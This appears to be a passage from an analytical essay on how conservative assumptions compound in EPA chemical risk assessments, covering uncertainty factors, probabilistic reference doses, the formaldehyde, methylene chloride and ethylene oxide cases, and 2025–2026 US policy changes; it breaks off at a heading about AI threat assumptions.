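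Some assessments still use fixed conservative inputs. *Health Risk Assessment for the Residential Area* (2022), a study of homes beside a former chemical plant, used default values chosen to put exposure at the high end of the range and could discuss uncertainty only qualitatively. *Health Risk Assessment of Dietary Chemical Exposures* (2025) reports that EFSA supports more routine use of probabilistic methods where appropriate, but notes that these methods require specialised expertise.

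### How strongly exposure assumptions compound

The formula for equally uncertain inputs gives the number of independent inputs, each set at its 95th percentile, that would produce each of these results. Ten such inputs would produce an estimate with about a 1 in 10 million chance of being too low. Finley and Paustenbach's estimates with ten or more variables often had about a 1 in 1,000 chance, which corresponds to three or four inputs. At most of the sites that Viscusi and Hamilton simulated, EPA's estimate reached the 99th percentile, which corresponds to two inputs. Dawoud and Purucker's drinking-water estimate corresponds to between one and two.

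Conservatism compounds much less in long exposure calculations than one would expect from the number of inputs, because some of the inputs are averages and one or two of the others usually account for most of the variation.

EPA's exposure estimates often exceeded the 90th–95th percentile target, as critics say. But in the studies that measured the excess, the estimates were at most about five times the 95th percentile, apart from the disputed soil-intake figures. Exposure inputs alone do not justify the White House budget office's claim that risk estimates may be too high by several orders of magnitude. An error that large would have to come mainly from an unrealistic scenario or from the potency figure, which these simulations did not test.

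## What tests of the toxicity defaults found

Toxicity is the other half of a risk estimate, and the exposure simulations held it fixed. For cancer, assessors express it as a potency. For most other harms, they assume that a low enough dose does nothing, and they set a daily limit by dividing an animal dose by several uncertainty factors.

### How a safe dose is calculated

EPA calls this limit a reference dose. The formula, as Baird, Cohen and colleagues (1996) give it in *Noncancer Risk Assessment*, is

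reference dose = highest animal dose with no observed harm ÷ (A × H × S × L × D × M)

| Factor | Gap it allows for |
|---|---|
| A | From animals to an average person |
| H | From an average person to a sensitive one |
| S | From a short study to long-term exposure |
| L | From a dose that did some harm to one that did none |
| D | Missing kinds of study |
| M | Any remaining doubts |

Each factor is usually 10 if the gap it covers exists, and 1 otherwise. Suppose rats in a long study show no harm at 50 mg per kg per day. Only the factors for differences between animals and humans (A) and variation among humans (H) apply, so the assessor divides by 100 and gets a reference dose of 0.5 mg per kg per day. If the study lasted only three months and the lowest dose tested, 50 mg, caused some harm, the assessor divides by 10,000 and gets 0.005.

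The basic factor of 100 is older than most of the evidence for it. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, trace it to Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration, who proposed it in 1954 without deriving it from data. They also meant it to cover the possibility that chemicals in food make each other more harmful. By the early 1980s regulators had dropped that purpose and split the 100 into two factors of 10.

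The toxicologist Renwick later divided each factor of 10 into two parts, one for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and another for how its tissues respond. For the animal-to-human difference, Renwick's limited data would have supported a factor of 10 for absorption and removal alone, but Renwick chose 4 so that the parts still multiplied to 100 and the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

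Part of the factor of 100 also has to make up for small experiments. With 10 to 50 animals per group, a dose with no observed harm could easily carry a risk of 1 to 10%, according to Baird and colleagues.

### If every ten were an upper bound

The critics' argument about compounding applies to these factors. If the true value of each factor varies from chemical to chemical, with a median of 3.2 and a 95th percentile of 10, the lognormal formula gives these results.

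| Number of factors | Tens multiplied together | True 95th percentile of the product | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 51 | 2 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 230 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

Swartout and colleagues (1998) did a similar calculation by Monte Carlo simulation, using one generic skewed distribution for every factor, and found overshoots of two to four times. They assumed that each factor of ten is an upper bound, and did not derive the distribution from measurements. Their result therefore shows how strongly the factors compound if that assumption is correct, but it is not evidence for the assumption itself.

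Gaylor and Kodell (2000) took differences between species from tests on aquatic animals, and differences between individuals from lethal-dose experiments on rats. The 95th percentile of the combined factor was 46, so the standard factor of 100 was about twice as large as necessary for 95% confidence. Under their distributions, a factor of 100 would be large enough for about 98% of chemicals.

Their result depends on the doubtful assumption that a typical chemical is equally toxic to animals and people per kilogram of body weight (a median difference between species of 1). Small animals usually tolerate more per kilogram than large ones, partly because they clear chemicals from their bodies faster.

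### Mice, rats and dogs

Baird and colleagues allowed for body size by scaling doses by surface area, as EPA did when assessing cancer risk. This correction is only 1.6 for dogs, but for mice it is larger than the entire factor of 10 meant to cover differences between species.

Chemicals also vary widely around the typical value. When Baird and colleagues used the harmless dose of a pesticide in mice to predict the harmless dose in dogs, the ratio of the observed dose to the prediction had a geometric standard deviation of about 5, so roughly a third of the predictions were too high or too low by more than a factor of 5. The researchers assumed that predictions for people would be about as uncertain.

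In one analysis that included variation between individuals, the dose from an animal study had to be divided by about 50 times the body-size correction to give 95% confidence of protecting people. That is a factor of about 670 for a mouse study, 290 for a rat study and 80 for a dog study, so the standard factor of 100 is large enough only for dog studies.

They then checked the official limits for 126 chemicals. Of these, 56% were low enough to give 95% confidence, but the share was 98% for limits based on dogs, 39% for rats and 23% for mice. Finkel's paradox about uniform rules applies here too, because the same factor of 100 gives very different margins depending on the test animal.

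### How often 100 is too small

Martin and colleagues compared several tests of this kind, including those by Sheehan (1990), Vermeire (1999 and 2001), Hasegawa (2010) and their colleagues. They also did their own calculation from distributions that Schneider and colleagues published in 2005. The table gives the share of chemicals for which a factor of 100 would be too small. The figures for Gaylor and Kodell and for Hasegawa are calculated from the distributions they reported.

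| Test | Mouse study | Rat study |
|---|---|---|
| Gaylor and Kodell | 2% (species not distinguished) | 2% |
| Sheehan | 12% (species not distinguished) | 12% |
| Hasegawa | 10% | 4% |
| Vermeire | 21% | 12% |
| Martin and colleagues | 24–36% | 15–21% |

Martin and colleagues gave most weight to their own calculation because it used human data and accounted for body size. The lower figure in each range assumes that tolerance rises with energy use, and the higher figure assumes that it rises with surface area.

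The data behind these tests also have weaknesses. The comparison between species used 63 cancer drugs, which doctors usually inject and which often attack dividing cells directly. The human doses were the highest that seriously ill patients could tolerate, so by definition they harmed some patients. An industrial chemical that people swallow in small amounts for decades may behave differently.

The data on differences between people have the opposite problem, because they came mainly from healthy adults. Newborn babies can clear a chemical much more slowly. In a comparison of 44 drugs that Martin and colleagues cite, the standard factor of 3.2 for such differences was too small for 70% of premature babies in their first week and about a quarter of full-term ones. It was large enough for every child over two months old.

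In the same distributions, dividing by about 15 would be enough for the median chemical tested in rats, so critics can call a factor of 100 excessive because it is nearly seven times too large. Yet 100 is still too small for at least one chemical in seven. The factor is therefore conservative for most chemicals but well below a worst-case value, and Martin and colleagues argue that regulators never meant it to be one.

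### The World Health Organization's method

Whether a limit is adequate also depends on how many people it should protect. The usual definition of a reference dose, a dose "likely to be without an appreciable risk", leaves this open. The World Health Organization (WHO) published a probabilistic method in 2014, and Chiu and Slob set out the same approach in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (2015). It works as follows:

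1. The assessor chooses how large an effect matters, such as a 10% increase in the risk of tissue damage, and what share of people may suffer it, such as 1%.
2. A curve fitted to the animal data gives the dose that produces this effect, with a confidence interval.
3. Distributions replace the fixed factors for body size, other differences between species, and differences between people.
4. Combining the distributions gives a range for the human dose, and its lower 95% confidence limit becomes the probabilistic reference dose.

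*Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* gives an example for HFPO-DA, an industrial chemical used to make fluorine-based plastics. The effect in this example is a loss of cells in the testes.

| Input | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Animal dose producing the effect (mg per kg per day) | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Divisor for body size | 8.0 | 15.2 |
| Divisor for other differences between species | 0.33 | 3 |
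| Divisor for the most sensitive 1% of people | 2.2 | 41.9 |

Taking the most cautious end of every row gives a reference dose of 0.0001 mg per kg per day. Combining the distributions instead gives 0.0005, which removes a factor of about five that came from compounding cautious assumptions. But the conventional reference dose, which uses fixed factors, is 0.001, twice the probabilistic one, so it was less cautious than a calculation that avoids compounding.

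Chiu, Axelrad and colleagues (2018) made the same comparison for 608 chemicals in *Beyond the RfD*, recalculating 1,464 reference doses with the WHO's probabilistic method. The official doses were generally within a factor of ten of the recalculated ones. At the official dose, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of people affected was often several percent. A typical reference dose therefore does not give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of people would be affected.

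*Recent Probabilistic and Computational Advances in Dose-Response Assessment* (Chiu, 2020) reports a much more reassuring median estimate of the share affected, mostly below 0.01%. The upper limit is far higher because the uncertainty is so large. The range for the human dose spans a factor of about 50 with the best kind of animal data and about 400 with the worst.

Much of that uncertainty is about how widely people differ. Whether the factor of 10 for human variability is adequate depends on how a sensitive person is defined.

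| Who counts as sensitive | Median factor needed | 95th percentile | Share of chemicals for which 10 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive 5% of people | 3.4 | 14 | About 90% |
| Most sensitive 1% of people | 5.7 | 42 | About 70% |

The 42 in the second row is the same as the replacement that Varshavsky and colleagues proposed.

The tenfold factor looks less protective when judged against a stricter target. Hattis and colleagues have suggested that a reference dose should give 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 people suffer even a minor effect. They estimated that if people took a tenth of the dose that affects 5% of them, up to about 8 in 100,000 would still respond for half of chemicals, and up to 2 in 1,000 for 95% of chemicals. These estimates rely on the far tail of a lognormal distribution, which nobody can check directly.

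The two kinds of toxicity estimate can imply very different levels of caution for the same chemical. Critics used perchloroethylene, the dry-cleaning solvent, to illustrate exaggerated cancer risks. EPA also uses uncertainty factors to set an air concentration it treats as safe for the solvent's effects other than cancer. Nielsen and colleagues (2023), in *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks*, put the upper limit on the risk of nerve damage at that concentration at 0.3 to 1.5 in 1,000. This was 30 to 150 times the cancer risk at the same concentration, which was 1 in 100,000, though cancer is usually the more serious outcome.

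Researchers have since extended probabilistic reference doses to 8,023 substances, according to *Advancing quantitative hazard banding using expanded probabilistic reference doses*. EPA has not yet adopted the method as standard practice.

### Cancer potency in rodents and people

Researchers can check a cancer potency estimated from rodents only for chemicals with good data on both rodents and people. Allen, Crump and Shipp (1988) found 23 such chemicals. They analysed the animal tests in many ways, and nearly all the results correlated strongly with the potencies from human studies.

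The correlation is good evidence that rodent tests rank chemicals by potency in roughly the right order, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high, because it would be the same if every rodent-based potency were ten times too high. The sample also favours agreement, because a chemical that is much weaker in people than in rodents may never cause enough human cancers to be included.

Goodman and Wilson (1991) looked at chemicals that cause tumours in rodents but have no clear record of causing cancer in people. They found that the human evidence was mostly compatible with the rodent-based predictions. This rules out some very large overestimates, but small studies are compatible with a wide range of risks. A study of workers that finds no extra cancers contradicts the prediction only if it was large enough to detect the predicted number.

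Most of the human data come from workers with high exposures, so these comparisons test the step from animals to people much better than the step from high doses to low ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser considered the step from high doses to low ones the most troublesome.

### Formaldehyde

Formaldehyde, a gas released by some glues and pressed-wood products, causes nasal tumours in rats. Finkel's critics on the 1994 committee used it to show how a risk estimate changes when data replace defaults. Their reply to him, the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, gives three successive upper bounds on the cancer risk from breathing air with 1 part per million of formaldehyde.

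| Basis of the estimate | Upper bound on risk |
|---|---|
| Default: concentration in the air | 0.016 |
| Amount reaching the tissue, measured in rats | 0.0028 |
| Amount reaching the tissue, measured in monkeys | 0.00033 |

Formaldehyde binds proteins to DNA in the lining of the nose. Researchers could measure these cross-links to estimate how much of the gas reached the cells where tumours might start, instead of assuming that the dose was proportional to the concentration in the air. The two changes lowered the upper bound 48-fold. The lower limit remained zero, so the range of possible risks became much narrower.

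EPA did not adopt the lowest figure as its standard value. The agency's database of toxicity values, the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), kept a potency equivalent to 0.016 until 2024, when a new assessment based on cancers among exposed workers put the upper bound at about 0.01. The estimate from human data thus reversed most of the reduction that came from the cross-link measurements. Because the new figure is also an upper bound, and EPA acknowledges uncertainty about formaldehyde's cancer hazard, it doesn't prove that the lower estimates were wrong.

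The US assessment is now moving away from these cancer figures. In December 2024, EPA issued its final *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde*, which found an unreasonable risk to workers and consumers. EPA did not count pollution around factories as a significant part of that risk, partly because its model used "extremely conservative assumptions", such as 78 years of exposure to the same high concentration.

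A year later, EPA proposed basing the evaluation on irritation of the eyes and airways during short exposures. The new draft no longer relies on the IRIS potency, as ALL4's *U.S. EPA Seeks Public Comment on Updated Draft Formaldehyde Risk Calculation Memorandum* explains. EPA argues that preventing irritation will also protect people from cancer, and that regulators therefore don't need the disputed potency.

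The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, supports the change and considers the IRIS assessment flawed. Researchers at UCSF told EPA that its approach "would severely underestimate human health risk". EPA still considers the risk unreasonable and is continuing work on a rule. Public comments closed on 2 February 2026, and Mondaq's *EPA Draft Risk Calculation of Formaldehyde Marks Potential Shift in Regulatory Priorities* later described the draft as still under consideration.

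### Methylene chloride

Methylene chloride is a solvent once common in paint strippers. The body breaks it down by two routes, and researchers suspected that the minor route produced the substances that cause tumours in mice. At high laboratory doses the main route becomes saturated, so a larger share of the solvent goes through the minor one. A straight line drawn from those doses would then overstate the risk at low doses.

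EPA used a model of this process to cut its potency estimate by a factor of 8.8. Finkel called the agency's 1987 draft one of the first tangible results of the campaign against conservatism.

The model needed values for blood flow, enzyme speed and other quantities, many of them uncertain, especially for people. A reanalysis ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values and found more than a 5% chance that the potency should have gone up instead of down.

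If more than 5% of the runs gave a potency above the original figure, the 95th percentile was also above it. An assessor who wanted a 95% upper bound should therefore have raised the potency estimate, even though the best estimate may have fallen. EPA had replaced a simple default with a more realistic model but had not carried the model's uncertainty through to the result.

Later evidence favoured the critics. EPA's 2011 assessment used distributions for differences in human metabolism and lowered the estimated potency of inhaled methylene chloride by roughly another factor of 50. The reanalysis had been right about how uncertain the first reduction was, but EPA's later estimate suggests that the reduction was in the right direction.

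### Why revisions tend to go down

The reply to Finkel argued that replacing defaults with specific data will typically lower both the risk estimate and its uncertainty. Such a pattern could arise because the defaults were too high, or because of which chemicals were chosen for study.

Suppose defaults overstate the potency of 50 chemicals and understate that of another 50 by the same factor. Manufacturers have some idea which are which, and they fund research on 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. They have a strong reason to look for evidence against a high estimate that they expect to reduce their sales, but little reason to study a product that regulators already consider safe. As a result, 80% of revisions will be downward, even though the defaults were right on average.

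Formaldehyde fits this description, since the cross-link research came largely from a laboratory funded by the chemical industry. That funding helps explain why the measurements exist for formaldehyde and not for thousands of other chemicals, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

EPA's preference for the most sensitive animal adds to the effect. Finkel points out that once a chemical has a positive animal test, a company has almost no incentive to pay for another, because a less alarming result would not lower the risk estimate and a more alarming one would raise it. Research into how the chemical works is a better investment because it can replace the default. The rule therefore discourages the tests most likely to revise estimates upward.

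Even without industry influence, chemicals with the highest estimates tend to attract the most attention. Some of those estimates are high because of chance or an unusually sensitive strain of animal, and better data will usually lower them.

Finkel wanted to replace a default only if it was no longer plausible, or if a plausible alternative gave a higher risk. The National Academies reply argued that this would make it too hard for new science to replace a default, discourage research and keep estimates at their default levels. The objection is reasonable, because companies will not pay for studies that cannot change the estimate. But it also implies that research is done partly because it might lower the estimate.

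Some revisions are upward, such as EPA's hundredfold increase for swallowed vinyl chloride. Counting revisions in each direction can't distinguish biased defaults from bias in which chemicals are selected for review, so broad comparisons are better evidence. Chiu and colleagues recalculated limits for hundreds of chemicals without waiting for a challenge, and found that the uncertainty factors were not generally too cautious. No equally broad test exists for cancer potency at the doses people usually encounter.

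## Which estimate should guide decisions

An official can know that an estimate is probably too high and still be right to act on it. A traveller who expects a 30-minute drive to the airport may allow an hour, because missing the flight would be much worse than waiting at the gate. The length of the drive is a factual question, but the right amount of spare time also depends on how bad it would be to arrive late or early, which can't be determined from traffic data.

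### What a percentile implies about costs

Suppose a regulator must plan for a single value of an uncertain quantity. Each unit by which the true value turns out higher costs U, and each unit by which it turns out lower costs O. If the planned value is at percentile p, raising it slightly wastes O with probability p and saves U with probability 1 − p. The cheapest plan is the one where these balance:

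p × O = (1 − p) × U, so U ÷ O = p ÷ (1 − p)

Planning for the 95th percentile therefore makes sense if underestimating is 19 times as bad as overestimating by the same amount (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19). Planning for the median treats the two errors as equally bad.

Compounding changes this ratio without anyone choosing to change it. The table assumes independent, equally uncertain lognormal inputs, each set at its 95th percentile.

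| Inputs multiplied | Level of conservatism | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 19 |
| 2 | 99.0% | 99 |
| 3 | 99.8% | About 460 |
| 5 | 99.99% | About 8,500 |

Many people would accept a ratio of 19 for a risk to health. Someone who multiplies five upper bounds is acting, probably unknowingly, as if the ratio were 8,500.

A similar rule covers yes-or-no decisions. The economist Talbot Page compared the cost of a false negative (treating a hazardous substance as safe) with that of a false positive (treating a safe one as hazardous). If a false negative costs 19 times as much, regulating costs less on average whenever the probability of a hazard is above 1 in 20. According to the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, Page thought that most environmental risks combine modest benefits with possible catastrophe, so "at least a reasonable doubt"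 about safety could justify regulation. The argument is stronger for products people can easily give up, such as food colourings, than for a chemical that hospitals need.

### When the mean is the right target

Harm is often proportional to risk. If a million people breathe a pollutant, doubling everyone's risk doubles the expected number of cancers. The expected benefit of removing the pollutant is then the mean risk times the number of people times the value of preventing a cancer, so the mean is the only feature of the risk distribution that affects the expected benefit.

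Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted regulators to use the mean for most health risks. In their example, scientists think there is a 90% chance that a chemical's risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The mean is 1.9 in 100,000, about a fifth of the cautious estimate but nearly twice the most likely one.

They also answered people who want extra caution about cancer because it is a terrible way to die. Someone who especially fears cancer should put a higher value on preventing it, but shouldn't inflate the estimate of its probability. Similarly, an official who cares most about weak readers should give their progress more weight when choosing a reading programme, but shouldn't exaggerate how well the programme works.

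Finkel agreed that the mean is the right estimate for a decision-maker who is neutral between overestimating and underestimating a risk, but he objected to calling any central estimate value-free. The most likely value has the best chance of being exactly right, but it doesn't account for the size of the errors when it is wrong. The median makes overestimates and underestimates equally likely, also without accounting for their size. The mean does account for size, and a cautious estimate gives underestimates extra weight. An official who asks for the "best estimate" has to choose among these, and they can differ by orders of magnitude.

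Comparing a rule's total benefits with its costs requires mean estimates of risk. Belzer (2012), in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*, calculated that EPA's defaults for water intake and body weight produce a dose estimate more than twice the average adult's dose. An analyst who uses them to count the cancers a rule would prevent will overstate its benefits. Belzer's objection to assuming 70 years in one home doesn't apply to such a count because someone else moves in when a resident leaves, as at the Superfund sites. Finkel pointed out that people who move away from one source of pollution may well move close to another.

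The mean is a poor target if the goal is to protect people whose risk is unusually high. The National Academies' *Standards for Risk Assessment* (2007) notes that public health programmes often try to protect children, older people and the sick, and a population average may not protect them. The law may also have partly settled which estimate to use. Finkel cited the Clean Air Act, under which limits on air pollutants must leave "an ample margin of safety".

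### The 1994 exchange over plausible conservatism

The National Research Council committee that failed to agree on default assumptions in 1994 published both sides of the argument. Finkel's side proposed "plausible conservatism", which would work as follows:

1. Scientists decide which models are plausible, and EPA adopts as its default the plausible model that tends to give the highest estimates.
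2. Assessors describe the uncertainty and variability in that model's inputs, preferably with distributions.
3. The official responsible for the decision openly chooses a level of conservatism from the result.
4. EPA checks its estimates against other evidence, such as the highest potency compatible with studies of exposed people.

Finkel would therefore be cautious about the choice of model but would not set every input at an upper bound.

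An industry coalition had likened EPA's estimates to an inflated prediction of how long a taxi takes to reach Dulles Airport, near Washington. Finkel replied that travellers want a cautious prediction. If passengers don't know whether they will find no queue at the ticket counter or a 20-minute one, few will allow ten minutes as a compromise. The mean would suit someone who had bet on arriving close to the departure time and didn't need to catch the plane.

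In the National Academies reply, his opponents on the committee used the same journey to argue against single estimates. They would tell the traveller that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, that there is a 20% chance of traffic adding 10 to 30 minutes, and that the chance of it taking more than an hour is below 5%. Someone catching the last flight of the day and someone meeting a friend could both use this information, but they would leave at different times. If assessors provide only one cautious number, the policy is decided by whoever chooses the assumptions behind it.

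Finkel protested that he had never asked for a single number, and his second and third steps support this. The two sides disagreed much more about what to do when models conflict. Suppose one theory implies that a chemical poses an unacceptably high risk and another implies that it poses none. His opponents would tell the official how probable scientists thought each theory was. Finkel considered the methods for assigning such probabilities too crude, and would keep the cautious model until scientists broadly agreed to replace it.

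The whole committee agreed that assessors should not report only the average of the two theories' risk estimates. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is zero and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000, the weighted average is 1 in 10,000, which neither theory predicts.

Yet Nichols and Zeckhauser had shown that ignoring the average can be a mistake. In their example, chemical A causes cancer in 1 person in 10,000 for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of causing cancer in 1 person in 1,000. B's average risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of A, but a regulator who compares upper bounds will choose A. If a million people are exposed, A causes 100 cancers a year and B an expected 50. (Nichols and Zeckhauser printed 10 for A, apparently a slip.)

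The average is therefore the right basis for choosing between A and B today, assuming that only the number of cancers matters. But an official who sees only the average won't know that further research could show B to be either harmless or ten times as dangerous as A. To decide whether to pay for that research, the official also needs the distribution.

Asking for a "central estimate" does not resolve the dispute. In 2006, the White House budget office proposed that agencies highlight central estimates, and it treated "central" and "expected" as synonyms. The National Academies review objected that a central estimate could be a mean, a median or several other things. Some users want one cautious number. For example, NASA engineers designing spacecraft air systems asked for a single limit for each chemical to use as a design target.

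### How unequal caution misorders risks

If every estimate were ten times too high, regulators could still tell which risks were largest. Nichols and Zeckhauser's main objection was that some estimates are much more exaggerated than others, so an agency may control a smaller risk and neglect a larger one.

This can happen even if assessors treat every input in the same way. Suppose an agency can afford to control only one of two pollutants. The number of cancers from pollutant A depends on one uncertain input, and the number from pollutant B depends on three. All the inputs are independent and lognormal with σ = 1.

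| Estimated number of cancers | Pollutant A | Pollutant B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 40 |
| Median | 61 | 9 |
| True 95th percentile | 314 | 154 |
| Product of 95th-percentile inputs | 314 | 1,240 |

An agency that looks only at the bottom row will control B and prevent an expected 40 cancers. Controlling A would prevent an expected 100, so relying on that row leads to an expected 60 additional cancers. A ranks first in the other three rows.

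Finkel replied that best estimates can also misorder risks. If B's mean is 150 instead of 40 and its spread stays the same, its median is 33. Ranking by the median still puts A first, although B now causes more cancers on average. Both upper-bound estimates correctly put B first. Using the same percentile for every risk can also misorder them. If B's mean is 90, its true 95th percentile is 347, above A's 314, even though A has the higher mean. When the costs are equal and the aim is to prevent as many cancers as possible, the mean is the estimate to rank by. Finkel suggested keeping the level of conservatism roughly constant across assessments and calculating separate central estimates for ranking.

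Nichols and Zeckhauser's real example was EPA's 1985 decision to cut lead in petrol. Critics worried the rule would increase benzene, which causes cancer. EPA had estimated benzene's risk by drawing a straight line from workers' exposures down to concentrations more than 1,000 times lower. For lead, it counted only harm that studies had found at or near existing exposures, and its estimate for heart disease covered only white men aged 40 to 59.

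This made benzene look worse compared with lead, but it did not change the decision. Even the cautious estimate for benzene from service stations was below four cancers a year, while the lead rule might prevent 5,000 deaths a year. Further analysis indicated that the rule would probably reduce benzene, because leaded petrol was ruining the catalytic converters that remove benzene from exhaust.

As evidence of actual misallocation, Nichols and Zeckhauser cited John Morrall's finding that cancer rules tended to cost much more per life saved than safety rules. Exaggerated risk estimates could explain the difference by leading to overspending on cancer, but so could the fact that some laws require strict control of carcinogens whatever the cost. The argument that unequal caution can cause deaths is sound, but nobody in this exchange measured how many it has caused.

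### Who pays for better evidence

Researchers tend to look for evidence that would lower a risk estimate, and Finkel wanted EPA to use this tendency by starting from high defaults. He argued that if EPA instead pooled all the animal tests, companies would have a reason to pay only for more tests of the same kind.

His argument and his opponents' fear that a demanding standard would discourage research can both be right. A company's expected reward from a study is the saving from a lower estimate multiplied by the chance that EPA accepts the evidence. A high default increases the saving, but a demanding standard reduces the chance of acceptance. If a study costs $2 million and a lower estimate would save the company $10 million, the study is worth funding only if the chance of acceptance is above 20%.

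An agency can therefore keep cautious defaults and still encourage research if companies know what evidence it will accept. EPA has taken a small step toward this for new chemicals. AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that in November 2025 EPA posted the values it uses when a manufacturer has not supplied specific information, such as how much of a chemical stays in the equipment after processing. EPA invites industry to submit representative data to improve these values.

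Governments or other independent funders still have to pay for research into whether a default is too low.

### Cautious screening and a single margin

Both sides in 1994 supported assessing risks in tiers. EPA had at least 189 hazardous air pollutants to deal with and could not study them all in depth. It could begin with a quick estimate that used cautious values throughout, and move on if even that estimate was negligible. If the estimate was high, assessors would collect better data and replace the cautious values with distributions.

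Compounding does little harm in the first tier, where a false alarm leads only to a closer look. The contaminated well fails the screen because its cautious risk estimate of 1.7 in 100,000 exceeds the limit of 1 in 100,000. A second assessment, using the distributions assumed earlier, gives a true 95th percentile of about 0.3 in 100,000, so the well passes. Compounding does harm when an agency never does the second assessment and bases the cleanup on the first.

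The second assessment also lets an official apply caution once, by choosing a percentile of the final distribution. In the two-pollutant example, this reduces B's estimate from 1,240 cancers to 154 and leaves A's at 314.

Applying the same safety margin to every central estimate is simpler but much less reliable. Finkel warned that it would make some decisions far too cautious and others not cautious enough. Ten times the median is almost certain to be high enough for a risk with a spread of 0.5, but it has a 1 in 8 chance of being too low for a risk with a spread of 2.

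### Best-estimate analysis of reactor cooling

US nuclear regulation offers a working alternative to stacked worst cases. Operators must show by calculation that an emergency system would keep the fuel from overheating if a pipe broke and the reactor lost its cooling water. They originally had to use conservative models and assumptions that the regulator prescribed in Appendix K of its rules.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Core Cooling Systems; Revisions to Acceptance Criteria* (1988) let operators model the accident realistically, provided they compared the model with experiments, estimated the uncertainty in the result and showed a "high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within the safety limits. Operators could still use Appendix K instead.

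The limits stayed the same. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards listed two of them: the metal tubes around the fuel must not get hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and no more than 17% of the metal may oxidise. The new option changed only how an operator shows that a reactor meets these limits, replacing the caution spread through the calculation with a single allowance for uncertainty.

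The size of that allowance was controversial within the agency. Replacing stacked caution with an explicit allowance only works well if somebody decides how large the allowance should be. Minners, who headed one of the agency's safety branches, agreed that the original rule was overly conservative. But he considered it a "fatal flaw" that the draft did not specify how much conservatism operators needed, because staff would have to judge each case ad hoc. The requirement in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still calls for a "high level of probability" and does not itself give a figure.

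The method is harder to apply to cancer. Engineers can test a cooling model against experiments, but nobody can measure a 1 in 100,000 cancer risk in a laboratory. Assessors could use the method for exposure, where they can collect data on what people eat, drink and breathe. For potency at low doses, the choice of model would still dominate the result.

### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

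The dispute entered US federal policy on 23 May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. Under the order, agency staff must be open about how likely their assumptions are and must document how uncertainty passes through their models. They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where "required by law or otherwise pertinent to the agency's action".

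The order does not ban conservative estimates. It sets no percentile, and its "otherwise pertinent" exception is broad. It is unclear whether the restriction applies only to assumptions that are both highly unlikely and overly precautionary. A single 95th-percentile input is cautious but hardly "highly unlikely", though the product of five such inputs might be. The order does not cover the non-scientific parts of a decision, so an official can apparently still choose a wide margin of safety as a matter of policy. It does not similarly restrict overly optimistic assumptions.

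One of the order's examples concerns the North Atlantic right whale. The federal fisheries service used a worst-case population forecast that, according to the order, it believed was "very likely" wrong, and an appeals court overturned the service's resulting opinion. The order also told agencies to review their actions under the Biden administration. *Fool's Gold* (Ellickson 2025), a critique for the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the order a bad-faith attack on science.

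EPA published its first report on carrying out the order, *Implementation of Gold Standard Science*, on 29 January 2026. The report mostly describes methods the agency already used, such as testing how a result changes when the assumptions change. EPA also cited the order when it reopened its formaldehyde assessment, according to Mondaq's *EPA Seeks Public Comment on Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA*.

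EPA made a larger change on 27 April 2026, when its deputy administrator, Fotouhi, moved responsibility for toxicity assessments from the central IRIS programme to the offices that write the regulations (*Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, 2026). Those offices must also review their past uses of IRIS values. EPA will keep the existing values public but add a disclaimer that they are not necessarily intended for use as regulatory limits. In the memo, Fotouhi repeated the critics' argument that when conservative assumptions are "stacked on top of each other", the estimated safe level can be orders of magnitude below natural levels.

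Fotouhi's example was ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment. Critics had said that its IRIS value was at least 10,000 times lower than the level that occurs naturally in the human body. That gap doesn't prove that the value is wrong. Fotouhi did not specify what level of risk the value represents, but suppose it is the concentration that adds a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million. If risk is proportional to concentration, the body's own ethylene oxide would add a risk of at least 1 in 100. About four in ten Americans develop cancer at some point, so a contribution of 1 in 100 would be very hard to detect or rule out.

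Fotouhi also estimated that the choice of dose-response model and the use of an upper confidence limit together made the IRIS value up to five times too strict. That effect is substantial, but far smaller than orders of magnitude.

EPA had already proposed, on 13 March 2026, to amend its 2024 limits on ethylene oxide emissions from sterilisation plants. It said that many medical devices cannot be sterilised safely and effectively any other way. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026), one of EPA's two grounds was that it should not have relied on the IRIS value. Earthjustice objected in its *Comments on EPA's Proposal to Repeal Public Health Regulations for Ethylene Oxide* that uncertainty does not release EPA from its legal duties and that the agency had ignored the health benefits people would lose.

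In this case, a regulator has to separate the factual question of whether the IRIS value is five times too strict from the value judgment about how much cancer risk to accept in return for a secure supply of sterile equipment. A more accurate potency estimate would inform that judgment but not settle it.

Moving assessments out of IRIS may also worsen misallocation. Fotouhi argued that each office should choose the uncertainty factors and dose-response curves that suit its own laws. Nichols and Zeckhauser had warned that risks become hard to compare when different parts of an agency use different procedures. If two offices apply different amounts of caution to the same chemical, EPA will find it harder to tell which risks are largest.

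## Whether cautious AI threat assumptions compound in the same way

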